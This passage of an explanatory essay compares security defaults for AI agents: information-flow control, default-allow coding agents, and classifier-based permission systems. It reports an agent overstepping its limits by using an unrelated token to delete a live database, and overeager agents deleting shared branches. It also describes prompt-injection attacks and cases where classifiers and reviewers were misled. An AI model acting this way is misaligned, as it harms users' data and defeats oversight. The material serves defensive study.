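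Products' default settings don't always protect against both untrusted instructions and data leaks. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes an experimental flow-control module that treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted and public by default. Microsoft describes this as secure by default and writes that a forgotten tool "fails closed rather than open". This is true for obeying instructions in the results, but not for sending the results elsewhere. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the module treats its results as public, and a tool that accepts only public data may then publish them. Developers whose agents handle private data should change the default.

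Microsoft has also proposed a better rule for tools without labels, which would mark results as untrusted if the tool reaches the outside world and as private if it requires a login. Both guesses err on the side of caution. A tool that reads local files without a login would presumably still need a label written by hand.

### How CaMeL and FIDES keep the planner clean

In the simplest form of flow control, one untrusted email taints everything the agent does afterwards. Two designs from 2025 reduce the problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Both build on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second, quarantined model reads the text but has no tools.

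In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the planning model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before anything runs. A separate interpreter carries out the program. When a step needs information from an untrusted document, a quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that each stored value has tags for where it came from and who may read it, and that a policy checks these tags before every tool call.

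For the invoice, the program might read the PDF, extract the amount and the account number, and pay if the account is on file. The PDF can't add steps to the program, but it does supply the account number, and a fraudster can write any number there. The source tag lets the payment policy reject a number that came from an unknown sender.

CaMeL's planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that performance was reasonable only after the researchers added each tool's exact output format to its description. They consider this a modest, one-time job. Tasks in which the next step depends on what a document says are harder to accommodate.

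*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that plans one step at a time. If a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the agent's current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it, which tightens the limits on the rest of the task.

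FIDES can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is a request, and the model can answer only yes or no. If it answers yes, the planner has it extract the details into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can cause a wrong answer or a false appointment, but can't use the yes-or-no answer to send the planner a new instruction. The policy still has to permit a calendar entry that depends on one untrusted bit.

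### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent and never against FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. When the researchers hid untrusted text in variables but switched off the checks on tool calls, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could still open a variable and act on its contents.

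The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels checked, no text hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, labels checked and text hidden | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text recovers many of the lost tasks, except in travel, where it mostly hindered the model because the policies already allow many tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure for FIDES from 41% to 68%. Costa and colleagues examined the failures with GPT-4o and found that most were intended refusals. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Better models won't recover those tasks unless someone relaxes the policy or approves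 the action.

The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the zero shows only that the checks work when every label is right. The test doesn't measure what happens when a label is missing or wrong, which is the situation a default has to handle.

The evidence on CaMeL's task completion is weaker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports 67% on the AgentDojo benchmark. This figure deserves some caution because Tallam and Miller work for a security vendor that proposes additions to CaMeL, and their reference for the figure points to a different paper. Kolluri and colleagues report that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30% on the same benchmark.

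FORGE suggests that agents can complete more tasks when their security rules are more specific. Palumbo and colleagues began with an agent whose only protection was a prompt that repeated the user's request. Attacks on it succeeded 14.1% of the time, and it completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. Adding rules about the history of each action cut the attack success rate to 0.9% and task completion to 62.5%. A conventional flow-control policy stopped attacks about equally well, but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. A company that writes rules for its own tools can thus have its agent complete nearly twice as many tasks as under the conventional policy, though still about a quarter fewer than without either set of rules.

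Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance when protected this way. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write its whole program, with branches for what might appear, before seeing the screen. The average program contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

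Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that this design doesn't stop. An attacker who can't add steps to the program can still make the screen misleading, so that the agent takes a harmful branch already in the program. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice might lead the agent to an attacker's website. Policies on the data help little here, since the click alone doesn't indicate what it will do.

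### When untrusted labels spread

The main objection to all of these systems is that labels only become more restrictive. An agent that works for long enough will read something untrusted and something secret, and from then on it can do very little. Researchers call this label creep. Microsoft acknowledges the problem in its module, where one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the report. A company whose agent keeps stopping for this reason may well switch the checks off.

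Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much the layout of a multi-agent system could limit the spread of sensitive labels. They divided tasks of 20 tool calls among five agents, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls ran under a sensitive label. When messages pass through intermediaries, each intermediary picks up the label too. With four sensitive calls per task, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points over direct links. Using more agents reduced the spread, but the number of links to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread.

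Even with ideal links, labels kept spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a way to relax the labels. The simulation ran no language model and counted every call under a sensitive label as a loss, although a real policy would permit many of those calls. The figures show how labels spread, but they probably overstate how many tasks fail.

Isolated processing is the most developed remedy. FIDES and CaMeL isolate untrusted text by giving it to a model without tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets the isolated agent use tools, subject to label checks on whatever it has read. In the simplest version, the invoice company could process each invoice in a separate session, so that the unknown sender's PDF couldn't taint the other eleven.

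Another approach is to estimate which inputs the model actually used. *Sightline* (2026) presents a tool that does this. With an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, the tool removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed a real dependency in 3.9% of episodes. Almost all the attacks in the test kept their labels. However, an estimate does not provide the firm guarantee that made flow control attractive.

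The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds, because FIDES tracks data copied from one place to another but not influence through the agent's decisions, as when a secret determines which tool the agent calls next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested this with a benchmark built by a rival team. FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases of such indirect influence and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where nothing had spread. The rival system missed 3 and raised 1 false alarm, as one might expect on a test its own developers designed, but the developers of FIDES, Costa and colleagues, had already described this weakness themselves.

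### When a trusted tool returns an attacker's text

Labels describe sources, and a trusted source can contain an attacker's words. Shivakumar and colleagues say that a trust label in their system, Agenra, shows only that somebody declared the origin trustworthy, not that the content is correct. GitHub's server for agents labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, the customer's text is also labelled as trusted.

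The invoice company has the same weakness in its supplier database. If a fraudster's account number gets into a supplier's record, the lookup tool will return it as trusted data. Labelling unknown senders as untrusted helps only if the label stays with the number when the agent writes it to the database.

More precise labels reduce the problem. In Microsoft's module, a tool can label each item it returns separately, so a database could mark the supplier numbers that employees assigned as trusted and the free-text notes as untrusted. Agenra lets a policy accept an address only from a named field of a named directory, which prevents the agent from substituting an address it found in an email. However, if someone has tampered with the directory, Agenra will use the wrong address.

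### Relabelling and approval

Because labels spread, a system needs a way to remove them, and that mechanism becomes a target for attackers. Agenra limits what can remove a label. In one example, an agent has to send the public parts of a confidential report. A small program written in advance copies the approved fields, and Agenra labels the program's output public, while the original report stays confidential. The email policy accepts only a message body that this program produced.

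Shivakumar and colleagues found a gap in the first version of their policy. It checked that the program had produced the text but didn't check the program's input, so it also accepted text that the program had made from an attacker's document. They closed the gap by adding a rule about the input.

The invoice company could use a similar program to relabel the due date and the amount, after checking that one is a date and the other a number within the usual range. Checking the format protects against instructions hidden in the data, but it can't show that the data is true. A fraudster's account number, for example, looks exactly like a supplier's, so somebody has to confirm it by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

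A person can decide whether to trust data when no program can. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that lets the agent ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which is then treated as trusted. In their example, an email lists ten jobs. A system that asks about each action would interrupt the user ten times, while Prudentia asks once whether the email is genuine. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that requests approval for every consequential action. Labels can therefore save people work as well as block tasks, but a comparison with an unprotected agent doesn't show this benefit.

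Prudentia doesn't offer a similar shortcut for secrets. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a person should approve each message containing private data, because whether the data may be sent depends on the recipient and the occasion. Endorsement is also risky, since mistakenly endorsing one forged email releases all ten jobs at once. The tests don't show how often that would happen, because the researchers counted the approval requests and assumed that people would answer them correctly.

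## The case for permitting by default

Refusing by default keeps agents from doing some legitimate work. In Yu and colleagues' Slack tests, for example, the gate that stopped every attack also stopped most of the ordinary tasks. People who prefer default allow think the lost work usually outweighs the harm that refusals prevent. Many of them build or use coding agents, which write and run programs. They argue that an agent is useful because it does things nobody listed in advance, that most unlisted actions are harmless, and that many mistakes are easy to undo.

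### Work that nobody could have listed

In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Simon Willison (2025) describes three side projects that he gave to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within 48 hours. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file, but Willison had turned these prompts off, a setting that users call YOLO mode. In one project, he wanted to run SLOCCount, a program that counts lines of code, inside a web browser. SLOCCount is mostly Perl, but some of its supporting scripts were in C, so the agent compiled those too. Willison learned about that step only when the agent reached it, so he could not have written a rule for it in advance. In another project, the agent took 40 minutes to get a text-recognition model working on awkward hardware while Willison had breakfast.

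An allowlist could cover this work only by permitting compilers, package installers and the shell in general, which would defeat its purpose.

Mario Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, concludes that the list isn't worth having. His open-source agent, pi, runs any command with the user's own privileges and never asks for permission. He calls the security measures in other coding agents "mostly security theater", because an agent that can write and run code has countless ways around them. Cutting off the network would stop the agent from leaking data but would also make it mostly useless, and he thinks attackers can work around a list of approved websites. He adds that everybody turns off permission prompts to get work done. Users who are uncomfortable with this can run pi in a container, an isolated workspace with its own files, or choose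 another tool.

The programmer Armin Ronacher uses Pi almost exclusively, and he notes that it also runs underneath OpenClaw, a widely publicised agent that people control through chat apps. Glukhov's *Pi Coding Agent Review* reports that the 14 August 2026 version of Pi still had no built-in sandbox.

The commercial coding agent Amp now runs every tool without asking unless the user has configured permissions. This used to require a special flag, and the older permission rules are still available as a plugin. Amp's *How We Think About Permissions* gives a reason that fits the change: models and people both make errors, and an environment built with that in mind works better than an attempt to prevent every error. It also describes two kinds of users, risk-tolerant ones who run several agents all day and cautious ones who review each step. A default mostly affects people who have never thought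 about which kind they are. Amp's manual also warns that untrusted code and other outside inputs can influence what the agent does, as Hanks (2026) notes in *Amp Coding Agent*, a post on another vendor's blog.

Jim Fisher, a founding engineer at the software company Granola, argues in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* that turning permission prompts off is safer than leaving them on. In his example, an agent asks to write a script and then asks to run it. Both requests look safe, he says, and someone who checks every step will eventually slip. He is more nervous about a colleague, Bob, who keeps the prompts on than about another, Alice, who turns them off. Bob's caution suggests that his machine holds passwords he wouldn't trust the agent with, while Alice has to limit her agent to credentials that can't do much damage. Fisher uses the slogan "auth, not approval" for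 relying on limited credentials instead of prompts.

### When permitting is cheaper

These arguments amount to a comparison of two expected costs. Let p be the chance that an unclassified action is harmful, H the loss if a harmful one runs, and B the loss from refusing a harmless one. Permitting the action costs pH on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p)B. Permitting is cheaper when

pH < (1 − p)B, which is the same as p < B/(B + H).

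Two hypothetical cases show how much the threshold can vary. Suppose that refusing a harmless command wastes one euro of a developer's time, so B = 1. On a company's live server, a harmful command might cost €10,000. The threshold is then 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, so permitting is cheaper only if fewer than about one unclassified command in 10,000 does harm. If the agent runs the same command in a throwaway container that holds only a copy of the code, a harmful command might cost only €10, because the developer can delete the container and start another. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%, so permitting is cheaper even if one unclassified command in twelve does harm.

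The agent is equally reliable in both cases. In *Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents*, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham treats an agent's bad actions as events with different probabilities. He argues that whether to skip permission prompts depends entirely on what the agent can reach, not on how much its user trusts the model.

B can also be larger than a euro. If a refusal stops an agent at 11 p.m. and nobody restarts it until morning, the company might lose €200 of work. On the same live server, the threshold would be about 2%. This is the best economic argument for default allow, because people give agents long tasks so they don't have to watch them.

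The formula also averages over many actions, which is a reason to refuse more often than it suggests, because some companies would fail before their losses evened out. If p is 0.01% and an agent runs 500 unclassified commands a day, the chance of at least one harmful command is about 5% on any day and 63% over 20 working days. A large firm can absorb a €10,000 loss every month or so, but a firm that such a loss would bankrupt needs a lower threshold than the formula gives.

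None of these developers reports a measurement of p. It is very likely that most unlisted actions in ordinary programming are harmless, but a company running an agent on a live server would need to know whether the harmless share is 99.9% or 99.999%, because the threshold lies between them.

### Containers and version control

A company can do more about H than about p. paulgp explains that an agent in a container sees a separate file system, and its owner decides which folders, tools and network connections to add. His own research agent can read a project's main database but can't change it, and writes its results to other folders. He also recommends git, a program that records successive versions of files, with a second copy on a remote server. He claims that the user can then roll back even the worst an over-eager agent can do.

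Git can restore only what it has recorded. Pulumi's *YOLO Mode Is the Right Default* mentions an agent that threw away a user's entire git stash, where people keep unfinished changes. Git also doesn't restore a deleted database or make a leaked password secret again.

The formula can take account of an undo that sometimes fails. If undoing works with probability r and costs U, the average loss from a harmful action falls from H to

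rU + (1 − r)H.

In the invented live-server case, suppose that the company can undo 99% of harmful commands for €5 each. The average loss per harmful command drops from €10,000 to about €105, and the threshold rises from 0.01% to about 0.9%. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the 1% of harmful commands that the company cannot undo. A company that wants to permit more should therefore look for irreversible actions first, because making reversible ones cheaper to undo would hardly change the result.

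Pulumi sells software for managing cloud infrastructure, and its article recommends running agents in Docker's sandboxes. The two companies teach a workshop on the combination, so the recommendation is partly marketing, but the design is still instructive. The agent can run any command inside its own small virtual machine. It can work on a copy of the project, leaving the original untouched. Its internet traffic must go through a program that blocks every address the user hasn't listed.

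So this design permits by default inside the machine and refuses by default at its edge. Fisher's proposal is similar because the agent may run any script but can't exceed its credentials. The strongest versions of the arguments for permitting by default therefore still rely on default deny. Their supporters apply default deny to network addresses and credentials because these, unlike individual commands, are few enough to list.

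Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Anthropic was introducing an alternative to sandboxing, but the complaint is plausible because a sandbox that blocks the address of a needed software library causes a false refusal, just as a missing rule would.

### Attackers look for the gaps

The formula treats p as a fixed property of unclassified actions. That is reasonable for accidents, which happen regardless of the company's rules. But an attacker who knows or guesses the rules will choose an action they don't cover, so the actions left to the default will include more harmful ones than ordinary use suggests. The estimate also becomes less accurate over time if attackers notice that a product permits whatever it doesn't recognise.

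In the invoice example, almost all of the agent's unlisted calls may be harmless, such as renaming a file or opening a new kind of attachment. But the call at issue changes a supplier's bank account because of an instruction in a PDF from an unknown sender. Suppose an employee would need €20 worth of time to check and make the change by hand, and a fraudulent change would cost the company the full €18,400. Permitting the call would then make sense only if the probability of fraud were below 20/18,420, which is about 0.11%, or roughly one such request in 900. Few accounts departments would assume a rate that low.

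The company therefore shouldn't use one p for everything its rules miss. It has to raise p once the agent has read text from a stranger. Information-flow control labels record when this has happened, which is one reason to keep them in a system that otherwise permits by default.

Zechner could answer that a coding agent has so many ways to do harm that blocking a few barely lowers the risk. He is probably right about an agent with a shell, private files and an open network connection. The invoice agent, though, has no shell and only one call that can change a supplier's bank details, so refusing that call removes the danger.

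### Effects that leave the sandbox

A container protects the computer it runs on, but Pulumi acknowledges that a container can't protect the cloud systems an infrastructure agent manages, because legitimate changes have to leave the sandbox to be useful. Pulumi would control those changes with previews, written policies, approvals and audit records. The same limit applies to any agent whose job is to affect the outside world. Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't stop the invoice company's agent from transferring the company's money to a fraudster.

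An agent that uses a model on someone else's servers also sends everything the model reads to those servers, including any personal data in the folders its owner has shared. Paulgp warns researchers about this and suggests removing identifying details first, or using a model that runs locally for the most sensitive material. His sample container includes the folder with the user's Claude login, and the agent in his demonstration could browse the web, so a prompt injection could in principle have sent that login to an attacker.

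Willison considers controlling network access the hard part of sandboxing and controlling file access the easy part. He prefers sandboxes on somebody else's computer, where code can't reach the user's own machine, but these don't protect secrets the user has copied into them. In 2026 he worked on what he calls an external sandbox, where the agent stays outside and only the code it needs to run goes inside. This can keep the agent's login away from that code.

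### The PocketOS deletion

The formula also requires someone to know H before the action runs. A deletion involving PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments, shows how badly people can misjudge H. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the incident about 30 hours after it happened, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the live database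 and the backups on the same volume within nine seconds.

Nobody involved correctly understood what the token could do. Crane had created it to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete data. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the token had the widest access Railway offers, and that narrower tokens existed but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane, however, complains that every Railway token had full powers. When Crane questioned the agent, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but plenty of people might have made the same guess.

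The staging volume held live bookings, although deleting it looked like deleting the throwaway container, with an H of about 10. The most recent other backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

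Crane's estimate of the loss turned out to be too high. Railway recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate disaster backups, and the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. So people underestimated H before the deletion and overestimated it the day after.

The incident isn't a clean test of default allow, because Railway's system treated the token as full permission to delete, and PocketOS had given the agent written instructions that should have discouraged the deletion. Neither company's account includes the approval setting Cursor was using. The incident does support Fisher's view that credentials matter more than prompts, since the request would have failed with a token limited to web domains. But to follow his advice, Crane would have had to know what his token allowed.

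Railway responded by making mistaken deletions easier to undo. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had always had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a request from a program took effect at once. Railway now applies the same delay to both. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also delays the deletion of backups. These delays lower H for every customer, including those who have never written a rule for an agent.

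### Rules that nobody tightens later

Some companies intend default allow to be temporary. They let a new agent run freely, watch what it does, and plan to write the rules afterwards. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reported on a relevant survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in October 2026. Illumio, a security vendor with an interest in the results, promoted the survey.

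Seventy percent of respondents said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which ranked last behind outside containment, human oversight, and instructions built into the AI itself. Some of the others may also define what agents may do, since respondents could name only two controls.

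Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, says organisations give new agents loose rules because it is hard to say what an agent should be allowed to do, and because they are reluctant to disturb a workflow that already works. They plan to tighten the rules once they understand the agent better, he says, "but that day rarely comes." This is a vendor's impression, not a survey result, but it fits what Thomson and Schinazi observed about tolerated faults in network protocols.

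Of the respondents, 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The rest would struggle to tighten permissions later, even if they intended to, because they can't base rules on behaviour they haven't recorded. A company that permits first and tightens later needs complete logs from the start and a date on which the unlisted permissions expire.

### Defaults graded by impact

Two AI industry papers avoid a single default for all actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to apply stronger controls as an action's potential impact increases. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, supports asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also lists among its open questions a possible future arrangement in which routine steps run on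 their own and people step in only for consequential, sensitive or low-confidence actions.

OpenAI's terms for grading include an agent's "effective blast radius", which is the harm that remains possible after all controls are applied, and its "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing it can finish before another person or system has to make an independent decision. The maximum completed effect is a practical substitute for H, because a company that can't predict how much harm each unlisted action will do may still be able to work out the worst the agent could complete by itself, and then lower that limit.

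In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. OpenAI would have the agent stop and ask, even if the supplier and amount are within the rules, because a renewal commits the company to a contract and nobody gave the agent that task. The payment's size is a poor guide to its impact here, so a company that graded actions by price alone would allow the renewal.

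OpenAI also warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools, where the company has no enforcement point. The Forum notes that permissions which expire after each task are a nuisance for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day. In the formula, these drawbacks of refusing belong in B, and a company that counts only the minutes lost to each refusal will set B too low. Neither paper reports a test of graded defaults, and companies that sell agents have reason to prefer a scheme that lets most actions run.

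Grading doesn't settle how to treat a tool whose impact nobody has assessed. OpenAI's answer is to treat any meaningful change in what a tool can do as a security matter, and to block new actions until the responsible person has reviewed them. The invoice agent could then rename files or save drafts without a specific rule, because the company knows it can reverse both. The tool for editing supplier records, which arrived unreviewed with a software update, would stay blocked.

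## The case for letting a second model judge

In an example that Anthropic adapted from its log of internal incidents, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The same command would have been fine if the user had asked for it. A list of permitted or forbidden commands can't separate the two cases, because they differ only in what the user wanted.

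Default deny would stop the agent in both cases, and default allow would stop it in neither. People who find both results unacceptable want a permission classifier to judge each unlisted action in light of the request.

Fixed rules are also a poor fit for some conditions that people can easily state. Developers often write security rules for Claude Code in plain language, in a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares these rules with the permission patterns that Claude Code can enforce mechanically. An automatic count found that patterns could cover 16.6% of the rules, and labels from human annotators suggest the share is lower. For instance, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects.

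### What auto mode sends to the classifier

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, is a well-documented system of this kind. It sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first covers calls that match the user's own allow rules and calls to a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. These run immediately. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without a check because the user can review and reverse them through version control. The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files outside the project folder, and these go to the classifier.

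The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't get a call approved by claiming, for example, that a target belongs to it. Anthropic also removes tool results, because an attacker's text usually arrives in them. If a planted instruction gets the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the call without seeing the instruction, because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

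When Anthropic included the agent's prose and the tool results in the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback of leaving out tool results is that the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. In the invoice example, it would receive the call to `edit_supplier_record` and the new account number, but not the PDF. If the accounts department had only asked the agent to pay the invoices due on Monday, the edit would go beyond the request and the classifier should block it. If the agent also had a standing instruction to keep supplier records up to date, the same edit would look authorised. An information-flow label would still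 mark the number as untrusted, so a company has reason to use both labels and a classifier.

The agent itself reads tool results, but a separate probe scans them first. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and follow the user's request. The probe doesn't withhold anything, so auto mode lets the agent read unlabelled content by default. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe and then make the agent propose a call that the classifier rates as both safe and in line with the user's request.

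When an agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, its instructions take the place of the user's messages, so everything in them looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, in case something that agent read has misled it. If this review finds a problem, the classifier only attaches a warning to the results.

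### The defaults inside auto mode

A classifier still needs defaults for things that nobody has described to it. Several of auto mode's defaults lean towards refusal. At launch, the classifier trusted only the repository the user was working in, meaning the project's files and their history. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, it also trusts the online copies linked to the project when the session starts, but not copies that the agent links later. It treats all other servers and services as external until the user lists them.

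Whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't given the agent permission to fix anything. The classifier also blocks the agent from force-deleting a folder if the command refers to the folder only indirectly and nothing in the conversation shows which folder it is.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that let the agent run any code, such as permission for every shell command or every Python script. Many users write such rules for convenience, but they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Narrower rules, such as one for running a project's tests, still apply. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that even a narrow rule can let a destructive argument past the classifier, and it offers a setting that suspends all of the user's allow rules for shell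 commands.

Other assumptions are more permissive. If nothing indicates whether a repository is public, the classifier assumes it is private and therefore an acceptable place for confidential material, though not for passwords or personal data. Anthropic has also relaxed at least one rule since launch. The current defaults allow the agent to send changes straight to a project's main branch. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quoted the defaults in March, when they blocked this because it bypasses review by colleagues.

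Most changes have added rules. Anthropic launched auto mode with just over twenty block rules, and the documentation now lists more than forty blocked kinds of action. One entry covers deleting a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, which would fit the PocketOS deletion. Even a rule that fits doesn't guarantee that the action will be blocked, because a model has to recognise the situation and apply the rule correctly.

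### Error rates at launch

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Only the calls it flags reach the second stage, where the model gets the same input but reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested its own product on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

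| | False refusals (10,000 real calls) | Missed dangers (52 real overeager actions) | Missed dangers (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If all 10,000 calls were harmless, the first stage alone would wrongly refuse 850 of them, while the two stages together would refuse 40. But adding the second stage raises the number of missed dangers in the synthetic set from 18 to 57, because it releases 39 attempts that the first had caught. The second stage also accounts for more than half of the misses among the real actions.

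Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine cases. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be one in eleven or nearly one in three. (The first-stage figure of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

The interval is also valid only if the 52 cases are typical. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set, and systems tend to do better on cases their developers tuned them on. Both are reasons to suspect the real miss rate is higher than 17%.

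In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but not a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

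### When a judge costs less than a fixed default

The comparison of expected costs for default allow extends to a classifier, with p again the chance of harm, H the loss from a harmful action and B the loss from a wrong refusal. If the classifier misses a share m of harmful actions and refuses a share f of harmless ones, its average cost per action is

pmH + (1 − p)fB.

In the invented live-server case, H is €10,000 and B is €1. With Anthropic's figures, m = 0.17 and f = 0.004, the classifier is cheaper than either fixed default whenever p lies between about one in two million and one in 1,700. Permitting everything is cheaper below that range, and refusing everything is cheaper above it. This is a strong argument for a judge, because a company rarely knows p, and the range is wide enough that the classifier can still be the cheapest choice when the company's estimate is far off.

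The upper end is uncertain. It falls to about one in 3,000 if the true miss rate is 30% and rises to about one in 900 if it is 9%. The calculation also omits the cost of running the classifier and treats m as fixed, although an attacker would look for actions the classifier tends to miss.

A false refusal often does little harm in auto mode, because the agent receives a reason for each refusal and can try another route. Anthropic writes that a false refusal usually results in one retry.

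A classifier can beat both fixed defaults only if m + f is less than 1, where m is the share of harmful actions it allows and f is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Otherwise, it blocks harmful actions no more often than harmless ones.

### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI released a similar option, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit files in set folders and run local commands, but can't reach the network. Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond these limits, which would otherwise wait for a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those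 refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The reviewer is a second Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it normally receives relevant tool outputs and the main agent's visible messages, both of which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. It can also look things up, provided it doesn't change anything. This access may let the reviewer work out where an account number came from, but it can also expose the reviewer to an attacker's text.

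In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by injected text. The 99.3% figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved.

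These figures don't show that Auto-review misses less than auto mode, because each company built its own test. OpenAI's overeager cases are synthetic, while Anthropic's 17% comes from real sessions. Anthropic's classifier also did better on synthetic cases than on real ones, though the synthetic cases covered a different danger.

Auto-review never examines actions that stay inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also report that people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

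### Two outside tests that Anthropic published

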